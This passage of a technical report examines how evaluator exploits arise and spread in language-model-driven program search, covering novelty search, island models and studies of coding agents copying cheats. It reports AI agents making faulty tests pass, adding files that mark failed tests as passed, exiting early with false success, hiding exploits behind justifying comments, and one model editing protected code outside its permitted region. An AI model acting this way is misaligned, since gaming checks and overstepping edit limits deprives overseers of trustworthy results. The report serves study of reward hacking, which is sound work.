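Lehman and Stanley tested the method on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, which drew them into dead ends that led towards it. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had. A third version selected robots at random. Each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations, and the table shows how many runs solved the maze.

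| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,300 evaluations on average, compared with 56,300 for the conventional search. On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than choosing at random.

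Later tests support the result for mazes with misleading dead ends. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared novelty search with a conventional search and with surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from a prediction based on earlier generations. In the most misleading maze, the conventional search found no solution in 100 runs.

However, a dead end differs from an exploit. The distance measurement in the maze was correct, and a robot that reached the goal still got the highest possible score. The experimenters could also recognise a solution without relying on novelty, by checking whether the robot finished within five units of the goal. In the four-points task, the faulty evaluator gives its highest score to a stretched layout, so a user who runs novelty search and then picks the highest-scoring program from the archive can still get an exploit.

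Novelty search removes the selection pressure to exploit the score itself. A program that tampers with the scoring code but produces ordinary output has no more offspring than any other program with similar output, because its behaviour isn't new. But if an exploit changes the output, the search may keep it as a new kind of behaviour.

### How an exploit can look novel

Suppose the behaviour in the four-points task is the width of the output, the archive contains widths of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and *k* is 2. A new honest program with a width of 0.9 is 0.1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.1. A stretched layout with a width of 10 is 9.0 and 9.2 away from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 9.1. Once that program is in the archive, a layout with a width of 100 has a novelty of 94.5. The search can therefore favour increasingly stretched layouts without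 using the score.

The third row of the maze table shows the same problem. With two outer walls removed, a robot could wander into the empty space outside the maze and finish somewhere new each time without learning to navigate it. Novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the conventional search.

Limiting the range of recorded behaviour helps. If the system records every width above 1 as 1.1, the first stretched program has a novelty of 0.2. Once two such programs are in the archive, any further one has a novelty of zero, because its two nearest neighbours have the same recorded behaviour. Novelty search then no longer rewards stretching, while a MAP-Elites grid would still reserve ten cells for it.

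A more detailed description of behaviour needn't harm the search if the range of behaviour is limited. Lehman and Stanley also recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently. This suggests that the designer of a program search can measure several aspects of the output to distinguish more kinds of program. But each extra measurement also gives programs another way to appear novel without improving.

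Programs can also exploit the novelty measure. If the search measures the text of the code, a long passage that never runs makes a program look new. If it measures the output, a program that returns random points looks different every time it runs. Engebraaten and colleagues suspected that erratic controllers reached rare cells in a similar way. If the behaviour description includes the score, a program that scores 10 is novel in an archive where no other score exceeds 1.

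Having a language model judge novelty, as ShinkaEvolve's filter does in borderline cases, doesn't guarantee variety either. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes an evolutionary system for recommendations in which a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours and decides whether it is new. The archive grew throughout the runs, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because the model admitted distinct ideas from a region the archive already covered. A comparison like that could count ten programs with the same exploit but different layouts as ten new programs.

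### Local competition and minimal criteria

Pure novelty search does nothing to improve programs once it has found them, which is a serious drawback when the task is to find the best layout. Both common remedies reintroduce the score but limit its use.

Novelty search with local competition compares each program's score only with those of its nearest neighbours in behaviour. A program's local score is the number of these neighbours it beats, and selection favours programs with a high local score, high novelty or a good combination of the two. With 15 neighbours, the local score can't exceed 15, so an exploit that scores 10 gains no more from local competition than one that scores 1.10 if both beat all their neighbours.

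The descriptor determines which programs those neighbours are. If the search compares code, a program with the multiplying line has mostly honest neighbours and beats them all, wherever it is. If the search compares widths, the first stretched program is far from all the others, so its nearest neighbours are honest programs. It gets the full local score of 15 and the highest novelty, and selection will keep it. Stretched programs compete mainly with each other only after many of them have accumulated. Honest programs in other regions then keep their local scores, as they keep their cells in a grid based on width.

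Flageat, Lim and Cully propose a method that runs 32 searches at once, some for score and the rest for novelty. All of them contribute to one MAP-Elites grid, where score decides which program keeps each cell unless the cell is empty, even if a program was found purely for its novelty. A search restarts from a random elite when the grid has rejected its results for a set number of generations. A search that had found a way to stretch layouts further and further would keep improving its cells and might never restart.

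Under a minimal criterion, programs that meet a threshold can reproduce, and novelty alone decides among them, so a score far above the threshold brings no extra advantage. Suppose the criterion in the four-points task is a score of at least 0.5 from the faulty evaluator. A program that doesn't use the exploit and scores 0.45 fails, while one that produces a stretched layout with a true score of 0.05 just passes. The exploit therefore lets poor programs reproduce, but they can't dominate through high scores. If the criterion instead requires all four points to lie in the square, and separate code checks this correctly, no stretched program can reproduce, but adding the same check to the evaluator would have fixed the fault directly.

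## How does an exploit pass between lineages when a language model writes the programs?

In the older island models, an exploit moves only when a program containing it moves, through migration or a reset. A language model that writes the mutations adds two routes that don't require a program to leave its island. The model can copy an exploit from an inspiration program into an unrelated parent. If every island uses the same model, its tendencies can also produce the same exploit on several islands independently.

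### Copying from an inspiration program

Suppose the mutation model is asked to improve a four-points program that scores 0.9 without an exploit, and the prompt also contains an inspiration program that scores 9 by multiplying its coordinates by 10. The model can copy the multiplication into the parent program. The child then has its parent's layout and the other program's exploit, even if the two lineages separated at the start of the run.

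A language model is much more likely to write a rare exploit if its prompt contains an example of it. Suppose the model writes the exploit once in a million programs unprompted, but copies it one time in ten when an example contains it. Over 10,000 prompts whose parent programs lack the exploit, the model would write it 0.01 times on average if no other example contains it, and 1,000 times if every prompt includes an example that does.

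The rule for choosing examples therefore matters as much as the rule for choosing parents. If one of 100 stored programs has the exploit and the system draws five examples at random, about 5 per cent of prompts contain it. DeepEvolve always includes the current best program, so if that program has the exploit, every prompt contains it. OpenEvolve's archive of top programs spans all its islands, which lets an exploit cross between them without migration. FunSearch prevents this by taking both examples in a prompt from the same island.

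Some systems directly encourage copying. *ShinkaEvolve* describes a crossover step that draws a second program from the archive and asks the model to combine it with the parent. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, lets the model search the whole database, for instance to find which changes produced rapid gains on other islands. An exploit that Vesper's screening step had missed would be prominent among those changes.

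Even a family-specific exploit can pass between lineages this way, since the model can copy the numerical optimiser along with the tolerance setting. As before, a grid based on output width keeps a child with the multiplying line from replacing a parent without it, while a grid based on code usually doesn't.

### One mutation model on every island

The earlier calculation that ten isolated islands would almost never all be exploited assumed that the islands search independently. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They had a language model change a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, without scores or selection. The programs, written in a simple purpose-built language, steered an agent around a grid.

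Pairing each of 50 wordings of the instruction with each of three starting programs gave 150 chains. In 87 per cent of them, the model used fewer than 20 program structures, where a structure is the program's control flow without details such as "left" or "right". A conventional operator that replaces random parts of a program reached about 143 structures per chain.

With one prompt wording, 30 separate chains from the same starting program averaged only 1.7 structures each, so most never left their starting structure. The islands in FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve also start from a common program. With another wording, which asked for exploratory changes, the average was 140 structures. The number also varied by model, from as few as one structure in a chain with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and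 prompt only once.

These counts show that each chain is narrow, which isn't quite the same as showing that separate chains end up in the same place. They also come from a toy language with no evaluator to exploit. Still, a model that keeps returning to a few structures is unlikely to give ten islands ten independent chances of avoiding an exploit. (The next section includes a case in which separate runs arrived at the same one.)

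### Agents that see a teammate's cheat

Direct evidence on copying comes from teams of coding agents, which are language models that work in several steps, using tools to read files and run tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a preprint, describes 17 preregistered experiments involving 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

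Each agent received a programming problem with a wrong expected answer in one of its visible tests, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled a submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

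Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because a team's record is more likely to stay free of cheats on a problem where few agents cheat. Vaid also ran a more controlled comparison, planting the record and varying the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
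| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 94 and 4 per cent figures also come from GPT-5.6 Luna, so the controlled effect for that model is smaller, though still large. One accepted cheat produced most of the effect, and further ones added little. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The 44 per cent in the first column is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Describing the evaluator was enough to start the cheating, and a shared task description might do the same on every island.

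In the experiment that checked for this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A filter for near-duplicates such as ShinkaEvolve's could therefore miss an exploit when an agent copies the idea but writes new code.

### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, which resemble a set of connected islands. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

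On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. An exploit should spread faster through random links, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

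Copying can't explain all of the spread on the first problem. The planted cheater had six neighbours, at most 3 per cent of the 191 live agents in its network, yet 11 per cent cheated in the first round, so most of them must have had another reason. Vaid found a possible one in a separate experiment, where 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Some agents therefore seem to have copied a neighbour, while others in the same networks, running on the same model and stuck on the same problem, thought of the cheat themselves.

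### Rejected cheats and warnings

Labelling a cheat as rejected reduces copying but doesn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid discusses two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents may treat the accepted label as permission. The difference between the labels supports this, and the agents' written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance. The second is that the record gives agents a method that passes the test, which honest teammates couldn't do. The copying of rejected cheats supports this explanation.

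Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

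Agents also carried cheating over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39 per cent of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if the first agent's record had been empty. In a program search that starts each request with a new prompt, the model could copy an exploit only if the prompt contained it.

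### Copying from programs for other tasks

Vaid's agents saw a cheat for the problem they were working on. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether models copy an exploit from programs written for other tasks. They first trained two small open models against a faulty test system until both exploited it. One mostly added a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The other mostly ended the test process early with a signal of success.

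Fourteen other models then had to solve new problems after seeing three, five or ten of these programs, with a note that each had passed the grader. Hu and colleagues counted a program as containing an exploit only if their code found one of three known mechanisms in it and it failed a stricter evaluator. The table shows the percentage of programs with an exploit for seven of the fourteen models. The first three columns cover the runs with ten examples.

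| Model | Configuration file | Early exit | Early exit, after six rounds of copying | Configuration file, through shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 59.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 83.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
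| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Models copied the configuration file more readily than the early exit. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare exit command is obviously unrelated to the task. In each of the 12 rounds of the shared-memory experiment, an exploiting agent and a clean one solved the same new task, and the clean one could consult both agents' code and results from earlier rounds. The clean agent copied less in this setup than when it was shown the examples directly.

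A low exploit rate on the first attempt can be misleading, because a program search returns to the same task repeatedly. When a model's first program failed, Hu and colleagues gave the model the error report and allowed up to eight further attempts. GPT-5.5 then used an exploit in 14 to 25 per cent of these cases with the configuration-file source, depending on the number of examples.

### When honest programs dilute an exploit

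The third column of results comes from a chain of six clean copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked one after another. The first copied from the original source, which was then removed, and each later one saw only passing programs from the one before it. On the complete set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the exploit over the course of such chains. On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved honestly at most half the time, the early exit became more common. Later programs hid it inside otherwise normal code, with comments that justified it increasingly persuasively, and other models then copied these programs more often than they copied the original ones.

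Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth. While exploits are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by

*R* = *kθ*<sub>1</sub>/*u*<sub>0</sub>,

where *k* is the number of examples in a prompt, *θ*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the model writes the exploit after seeing exactly one example of it, and *u*<sub>0</sub> is its chance of passing without an exploit when all the examples are honest. With five examples and *θ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, *R* is about 0.63 on an easy task with *u*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8, so the exploit dies out. On a hard task with *u*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, *R* is 2.5 and it spreads.

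For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimated *R* was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploited example contained comments defending the exploit, and below 1 when it didn't. A direct test of dilution added honest programs to the candidates. The formula predicted that the exploit would decline once honest programs made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. The exploit persisted at 36 per cent and declined at 53 and 69 per cent.

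This is encouraging for diversity, since a population with many honest lineages has more honest examples to show the model. But in these chains, every passing program was equally likely to become an example. If a search draws an exploited program *w* times as often as an honest one, *R* is *w* times as large while exploits are rare. With *w* = 10, *R* for the easy task rises from 0.63 to 6.3. Under FunSearch's formula at a temperature of 1, an exploited program that scores 10 is about 8,100 times as likely to be drawn as an honest one that scores 1, so no realistic number of honest programs would dilute it.

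### Which models copy

The two studies seem to disagree about which models tend to copy. In Vaid's tests, every OpenAI model copied and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all on its first attempt.

The studies tested different models under different conditions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and no honest way to pass. The models Hu and colleagues tested had no such rule, could in principle solve the task, and saw examples from other tasks. Vaid suggests that the order of the models may depend on the setting.

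Hu and colleagues point out that a model may rarely copy an exploit because it can't implement it. Vaid considers this unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test each time. Copying also varies between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file almost five times as often as Claude Opus 5 in the same test. A designer who wants a mutation model that resists copying exploits would have to test the particular version with the prompts used in the search.

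### How far the results apply to program search

Neither study ran an evolutionary search, but a search with a program database shares their main feature. The model sees earlier code along with a sign that the code did well, such as the scores in the prompts that *ThetaEvolve* describes. The programs in these prompts are for the same task, as in Vaid's record, so the model can reuse a line almost unchanged. Language models also wrote nearly all of these programs, and in one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases but the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84.

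Other features differ, and not all in the same direction:

- Vaid's agents had to break a stated rule in order to copy. A prompt that only asks for a higher score doesn't have that obstacle, so a mutation model might copy more often.
- Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating. A program search usually leaves room for honest improvement, at least until honest programs reach the limit, as they do at a score of 1 in the four-points task.
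- Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained their sources to exploit the tests. The copying rates therefore don't indicate how often a first exploit appears.
- Rejected cheats stayed visible in Vaid's record, whereas FunSearch discards invalid programs. The results on rejection apply mainly to systems that keep failed attempts in the prompt.
- The agents had no parents or offspring. In a program search, a copied exploit also passes to the child's descendants and can displace honest programs.

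The 94 per cent figure makes it unsafe to assume that an exploit stays in its lineage just because no program migrates, but it is not an estimate of how often a mutation model would copy an exploit.

### Mixing model families

If sharing a model makes islands alike, using different models should make them less alike. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The system ran four MAP-Elites searches in parallel, each with a different model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, every search sent its best program to the others, which used it as an opponent and stored it if its cell was empty.

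The four searches together made 248 model calls per round, almost the same as the single search's 250. Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four final grids and kept the best program in each cell.

| Set-up | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four searches with the same model filled no more cells than a single search did, which fits the idea that a model's habits limit variety. The mixed set-up's lead in QD-score is less certain, because the same-model searches had the highest final score according to a graph caption in *DEI*. As a held-out check, Donaghy and Rastogi tested the best programs against opponents written by people. The mixed set-up did best for all four models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it led by only 85 to 82.5 per cent, well within the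 variation between runs.

*DEI* doesn't measure exploits, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether mixing models limits them. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of being prone to a certain exploit, independently of the others, and a prone model finds it on every island it works on. With one model, the exploit appears on every island in 10 per cent of searches. With four models on separate islands, it appears on every island in only 0.01 per cent of searches, but on at least one island in about 34 per cent. Under these assumptions, mixing makes it more likely both that some lineages stay free of the exploit and that the highest-scoring program uses it. Models with similar training data would be less independent than this assumes.

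The benefit also depends on keeping the models on separate islands. ShinkaEvolve uses several models within one search. If one of four models writes an exploit once in 1,000 programs and the others never do, an island of 10,000 programs that uses all four equally has a 92 per cent chance of producing it. With one model per island, three quarters of the islands would never produce it themselves.

A search that hasn't found an exploit could still receive it from another search. In *DEI*, between 42 and 48 per cent of the programs that arrived from a search using a different model landed in empty cells, compared with 9 to 35 per cent when all the searches used the same model. Searches that use different models therefore accept more of each other's programs, including any that behave unusually because of an exploit.

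In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy exploits. A model that does this would protect its island from exploits in inspiration programs, but not necessarily from those in migrants, because a migrant's children inherit the exploit without the model copying it.

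## What happened when diverse populations met flawed evaluators?

Most of the direct evidence is accidental. Researchers used islands or a grid to find better programs, discovered a flaw in their evaluator, and described what happened in a paper about something else. CacheCraft, the system in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, comes closest to an experiment because its developers ran much the same search several times with different diversity settings.

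### Choosing what a language model remembers

CacheCraft's task concerns the KV cache, a language model's working memory. As the model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token, and it uses them each time it generates a new token. For long prompts the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so an eviction policy discards the entries of many tokens after the model processes the prompt and before it begins to answer.

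Each program in the search is one such policy, with two functions. The first scores each token's importance using measurements such as how much attention the model paid to it, and the second picks the tokens to keep. The evaluator applies the policy to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tests it on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding a fact in a long text. With its whole cache, the model scores 95.7 out of 100 on prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

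During the search, a policy was supposed to discard 83 per cent of the tokens, leaving 696 out of 4,096. For many of the final tests, the researchers raised this to 88 per cent, leaving 491. Their best honest policy, which evolved from a different starting program, scores about 91 when it discards 83 per cent and about 85 at 88 per cent.

### Five missing characters

The function that picks the tokens ended with this line, where `k` is the number of tokens the policy may keep:

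`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

`argpartition` lists the positions of all the tokens, with the `k` most important ones at the end, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those last `k`. Suppose a prompt has six tokens with importance scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, and the policy may keep two. `argpartition` puts the positions of the fourth and second tokens last, and the slice returns only those two. Without the slice, the function returns all six tokens, so the policy discards nothing.

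In two of CacheCraft's runs, the mutation model wrote a version of this line without the slice. The evaluator treated the returned list as the tokens to keep and never compared its length with the number allowed. Both runs reported a best score of 95.6, almost the same as the score with the whole cache.

This exploit is general, because deleting five characters works with any formula for importance. But unlike the line that multiplies coordinates by 10, it yields a fixed score. A policy that keeps every token scores about 95.6 whether its importance scores are excellent or random. Isolation can sometimes defeat an exploit with a fixed score by giving programs without the exploit time to improve beyond that score. That was hardly possible here, because a policy that discards most of the cache has little chance of beating one that keeps all of it.

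CacheCraft's grid offered no protection either, because removing five characters barely changes the code length and embedding that it measures. The rule for choosing parents gave a program's score a weight of 0.7 and its recency a weight of 0.3, and a new exploit does well on both.

### Five runs with different settings

The researchers wanted to know whether more diversity would help the search move from its original family of importance formulas to a better family they had already found by other means. They weren't studying exploits. A first run with three islands had stayed in the original family. They then made four more runs from the same kind of starting program, with more islands, larger populations and more frequent migration. They also varied the language model's temperature, which here controls how random its writing is, not how the database picks parents.

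Each run had 500 iterations. The table gives the settings, the reported score of each run's top-scoring program, and that program's score after the researchers restored the missing slice.

| Run | Islands | Population | Model temperature | Migration interval | Share that migrates | Reported score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 20 | 15% | 73.4 | – |
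| Follow-up 1 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 10 | 25% | 28.9 | – |
| Follow-up 2 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 10 | 25% | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Follow-up 3 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 10 | 25% | 20.6 | – |
| Follow-up 4 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 5 | 30% | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The scores are not all directly comparable, because the original run's 73.4 is for discarding 83 per cent of the tokens and the two repaired scores are for the harder setting of 88 per cent. The paper also lists 73.6 for the second follow-up run, apparently its repaired score at the easier setting, which would put it level with the original run.

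Every run stayed within the original family of formulas. The extra islands and larger populations therefore didn't produce the new ideas they were meant to, and the only scores far above the original run's came from the exploit.

The researchers became suspicious because the two scores of 95.6 almost matched the score with no compression. They checked which tokens the policies kept and found that both kept all of them. If they hadn't known the model's full-cache score, they couldn't have spotted the flaw from the evaluator's output.

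The repaired evaluator checks that a policy returns exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. It treats a program that breaks these rules as invalid instead of giving it a low score. This keeps the program out of the grid, where even a low-scoring program can occupy an empty cell and later become a parent.

Policies that keep whole chunks of text can't meet an exact token limit, so they follow a looser rule. Their lists must be non-empty, free of duplicates and equally long for every prompt in a batch, but the function that selects the chunks determines how many tokens remain. As described, the rule sets no upper limit on that number, so it protects the evaluator only if the search can't alter the function.

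The second and fourth follow-up policies had identical reported scores, but their repaired scores differ by 41 points. The second scores 68.2, close to the 69.2 of ChunkKV, a method designed by people. The fourth scores 27.0, which makes it useless. Once a policy keeps everything, its importance formula no longer affects its score, so selection stops favouring good formulas and later edits can ruin them unnoticed. This may have happened in the fourth run, but the two runs without a reported exploit ended at 28.9 and 20.6, so the fourth run's formula may have been poor all along.

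### Why the runs are not a controlled comparison

With only one run for each setting, the table is weak evidence that diversity encourages exploits. The run with three islands reported no exploit, while two of the four runs with more islands reported one. But if the settings made no difference and two of the five runs were going to find the exploit, the three-island run would still miss it 60 per cent of the time.

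Several settings also changed together. Both runs at a temperature of 0.7 stayed clean, and the two exploits appeared at 0.9 and 1.0, so the table would support an explanation based on temperature about as well as one based on islands. (A later run that found the same exploit used a temperature of 0.5, which counts against that explanation, but it was three times as long.)

The migration settings make even the direction of the comparison unclear. The follow-up runs had more islands but also shorter migration intervals, which make islands less isolated. In the paper's pseudocode, each iteration writes one program on one island, and the interval counts iterations. On that reading, an island in the original run produced about seven programs between migrations. With nine islands the figure was about one, and with 12 it was less than half. Elsewhere, the paper gives the interval in generations.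 If a generation means one new program on every island, the figures become 20, 10 and 5. On both readings the islands were less isolated in the follow-up runs, so those runs don't test what happens when lineages develop separately.

However, all five runs had the same number of iterations. Under the earlier model of isolated islands, the chance of finding an exploit depends on the total number of programs, not on how many islands they are divided among. The results are consistent with that prediction, but five runs are too few to test it well.

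### An honest program leads, then disappears

For a later, much longer search, the researchers rewrote the starting program so that only the importance formula could be edited, and they made the measurements used by the better family of formulas more visible to the model. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, each with 12 islands and a population of 600, but two stalled before saving any results, leaving only the run with random seed 1337.

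At iteration 1073, the best program in that run combined the better family's three measurements in different proportions from the researchers' best policy, which was the best known solution. It scored 90.51 on the evaluator's small first test and 90.70 on the larger second test, within about half a point of that policy. Its lineage had started far from that solution and came close to it without exploiting the evaluator.

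By iteration 1264, the leader was a program from a different lineage on another island, which scored 96.06 on the first test and 95.61 on the second. Its selection function no longer included the slice. The evaluator's combined score weights the second test three times as heavily as the first, so this exploit scored about 95.7 overall, compared with about 90.7 for the program that didn't exploit the evaluator.

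This time the model wasn't supposed to change the selection function. Markers in the file enclosed the part the model was allowed to edit, and a comment explained them. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied the model's edits didn't reject changes outside them. Earlier in the run, an edit on another island had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5. According to the researchers, the honest lineage had kept its protected code intact only by accident.

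The paper is inconsistent about the check on the number of tokens. One appendix lists it among the rules for the long run, but a policy that returned every token would have failed that check. The main text says the rules were strengthened after the slice went missing in one of these longer searches. Most plausibly, the written rules contained the check before the evaluator enforced it.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that the search discarded the program from iteration 1073. The archive should have guarded against this, since it had 12 islands, each with its own grid, and an exploit on one island needn't remove an honest program on another. The researchers could still publish the program's formula and scores, but later rounds could no longer build on it.

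The paper doesn't trace how the program was lost. The limit of 600 programs is an unlikely cause, because only about 12 per cent of the model's 1,500 proposals, or roughly 180, passed the evaluator's tests, and the limit removes the lowest-scoring programs first. In a grid, only a higher-scoring program can replace the one in a cell. The lost program had been the best in the search, so its replacement was either a better honest program, which the researchers would presumably have reported, or a program with the exploit. The exploit could have migrated to that island, or the model could have deleted the slice there too.

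An edit outside the permitted region created the exploit, but selection put the exploit in first place because it scored five points more. Selection would have done the same if the edit had been inside the permitted region, as it was in the shorter runs. This weakens the researchers' argument that the edit was to blame and that selection didn't push the search away from the better family.

### The same edit in separate runs

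The model deleted the same slice in three separate runs. The runs exchanged no programs, but they shared a language model, nearly the same selection function and an evaluator with the same gap. Opponents of the diversity argument would expect this result.

At least three of the 4,000 iterations across the six runs produced the exploit independently, a rate of roughly one in 1,300. In a run of 500 iterations with 12 islands, each island writes about 42 programs. If the islands were completely isolated, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding the exploit, and on average fewer than one of the 12 would find it. The exploit would still be the highest-scoring program in about 31 per cent of searches. At this rate, isolation in CacheCraft would have preserved many lineages free of the exploit, but it would not have stopped the exploit from scoring highest.

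### An average that hid the damage

CacheCraft's evaluator lacked a check, whereas the first evaluator for one of MadEvolve's cosmology tasks made correct measurements but combined them badly. The task is to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution now. The evaluator compares a program's reconstruction with the true answer in a simulated universe and calculates a separate correlation for structures of each size, where 1 is a perfect match.

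At first, Li and colleagues used the average of these correlations as the score. This led the search to algorithms that lost much of their accuracy on large structures while gaining slightly on small ones. Those algorithms were useless for the intended purpose, because cosmologists look for traces of sound waves from the early universe mainly in large structures.

Suppose the evaluator measures ten sizes, two large and eight small. A balanced algorithm has a correlation of 0.95 on the large sizes and 0.70 on the small ones, for an average of 0.75. Another algorithm has 0.60 on the large sizes and 0.80 on the small ones, for an average of 0.76. The search ranks the second algorithm higher, although it has lost the information the scientists wanted.

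How the evaluator spaces its measurements can have a similar effect. In the published runs, the score covers 50 structure sizes, specified by wavenumbers from 0.01 to 0.5, with lower wavenumbers for larger structures. The wavenumbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which places about 59 per cent of them below 0.1. Even spacing on a linear scale would have placed only about 18 per cent there, giving large structures much less weight in the score.

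No axis of MadEvolve's grid measures accuracy on large structures, so the grid couldn't separate balanced and unbalanced algorithms into different cells on that basis. The archive of top programs ranks them by the same score, and MadEvolve's prompts include the best program overall as an example. These parts of the system would have preserved the unbalanced algorithms and shown them to the model.

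Separate islands would not have helped much either. Before MadEvolve ranks a program, it adjusts the program's numerical constants to raise its score. If the score undervalues large structures, this step pushes every suitable program towards the same trade-off, whichever island it is on. The exploit can therefore appear on any island without migrating there and without the language model writing it.

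Li and colleagues added a penalty for low correlations on large structures, which they report effectively ended the exploitation. For this task, they computed fitness on one simulated universe and kept others to test whether an algorithm works elsewhere. That is a good check for overfitting to one simulation, but more test data would not have revealed the exploit, because an average that undervalues large structures does so in every simulation.

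### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to two AI safety problems, and both exposed weaknesses in the evaluator.

The larger project was a search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design called an attention probe and tested about 2,500 alternatives, scoring each by a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data.

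The programs improved on their starting point on new test data, but by less than the search's scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to luck. A probe's performance depends on the random numbers that training starts from, and they believe a large early improvement in the search came from lucky starting numbers. They reduced the problem by having the evaluator train each design several times. A diverse population doesn't prevent this problem, because it comes from chance rather than an exploit.

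The test results also show a drawback that the search's score missed because it left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The table compares error rates for the original design and two designs from the search, one from an early stage and one from the end. The overall error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

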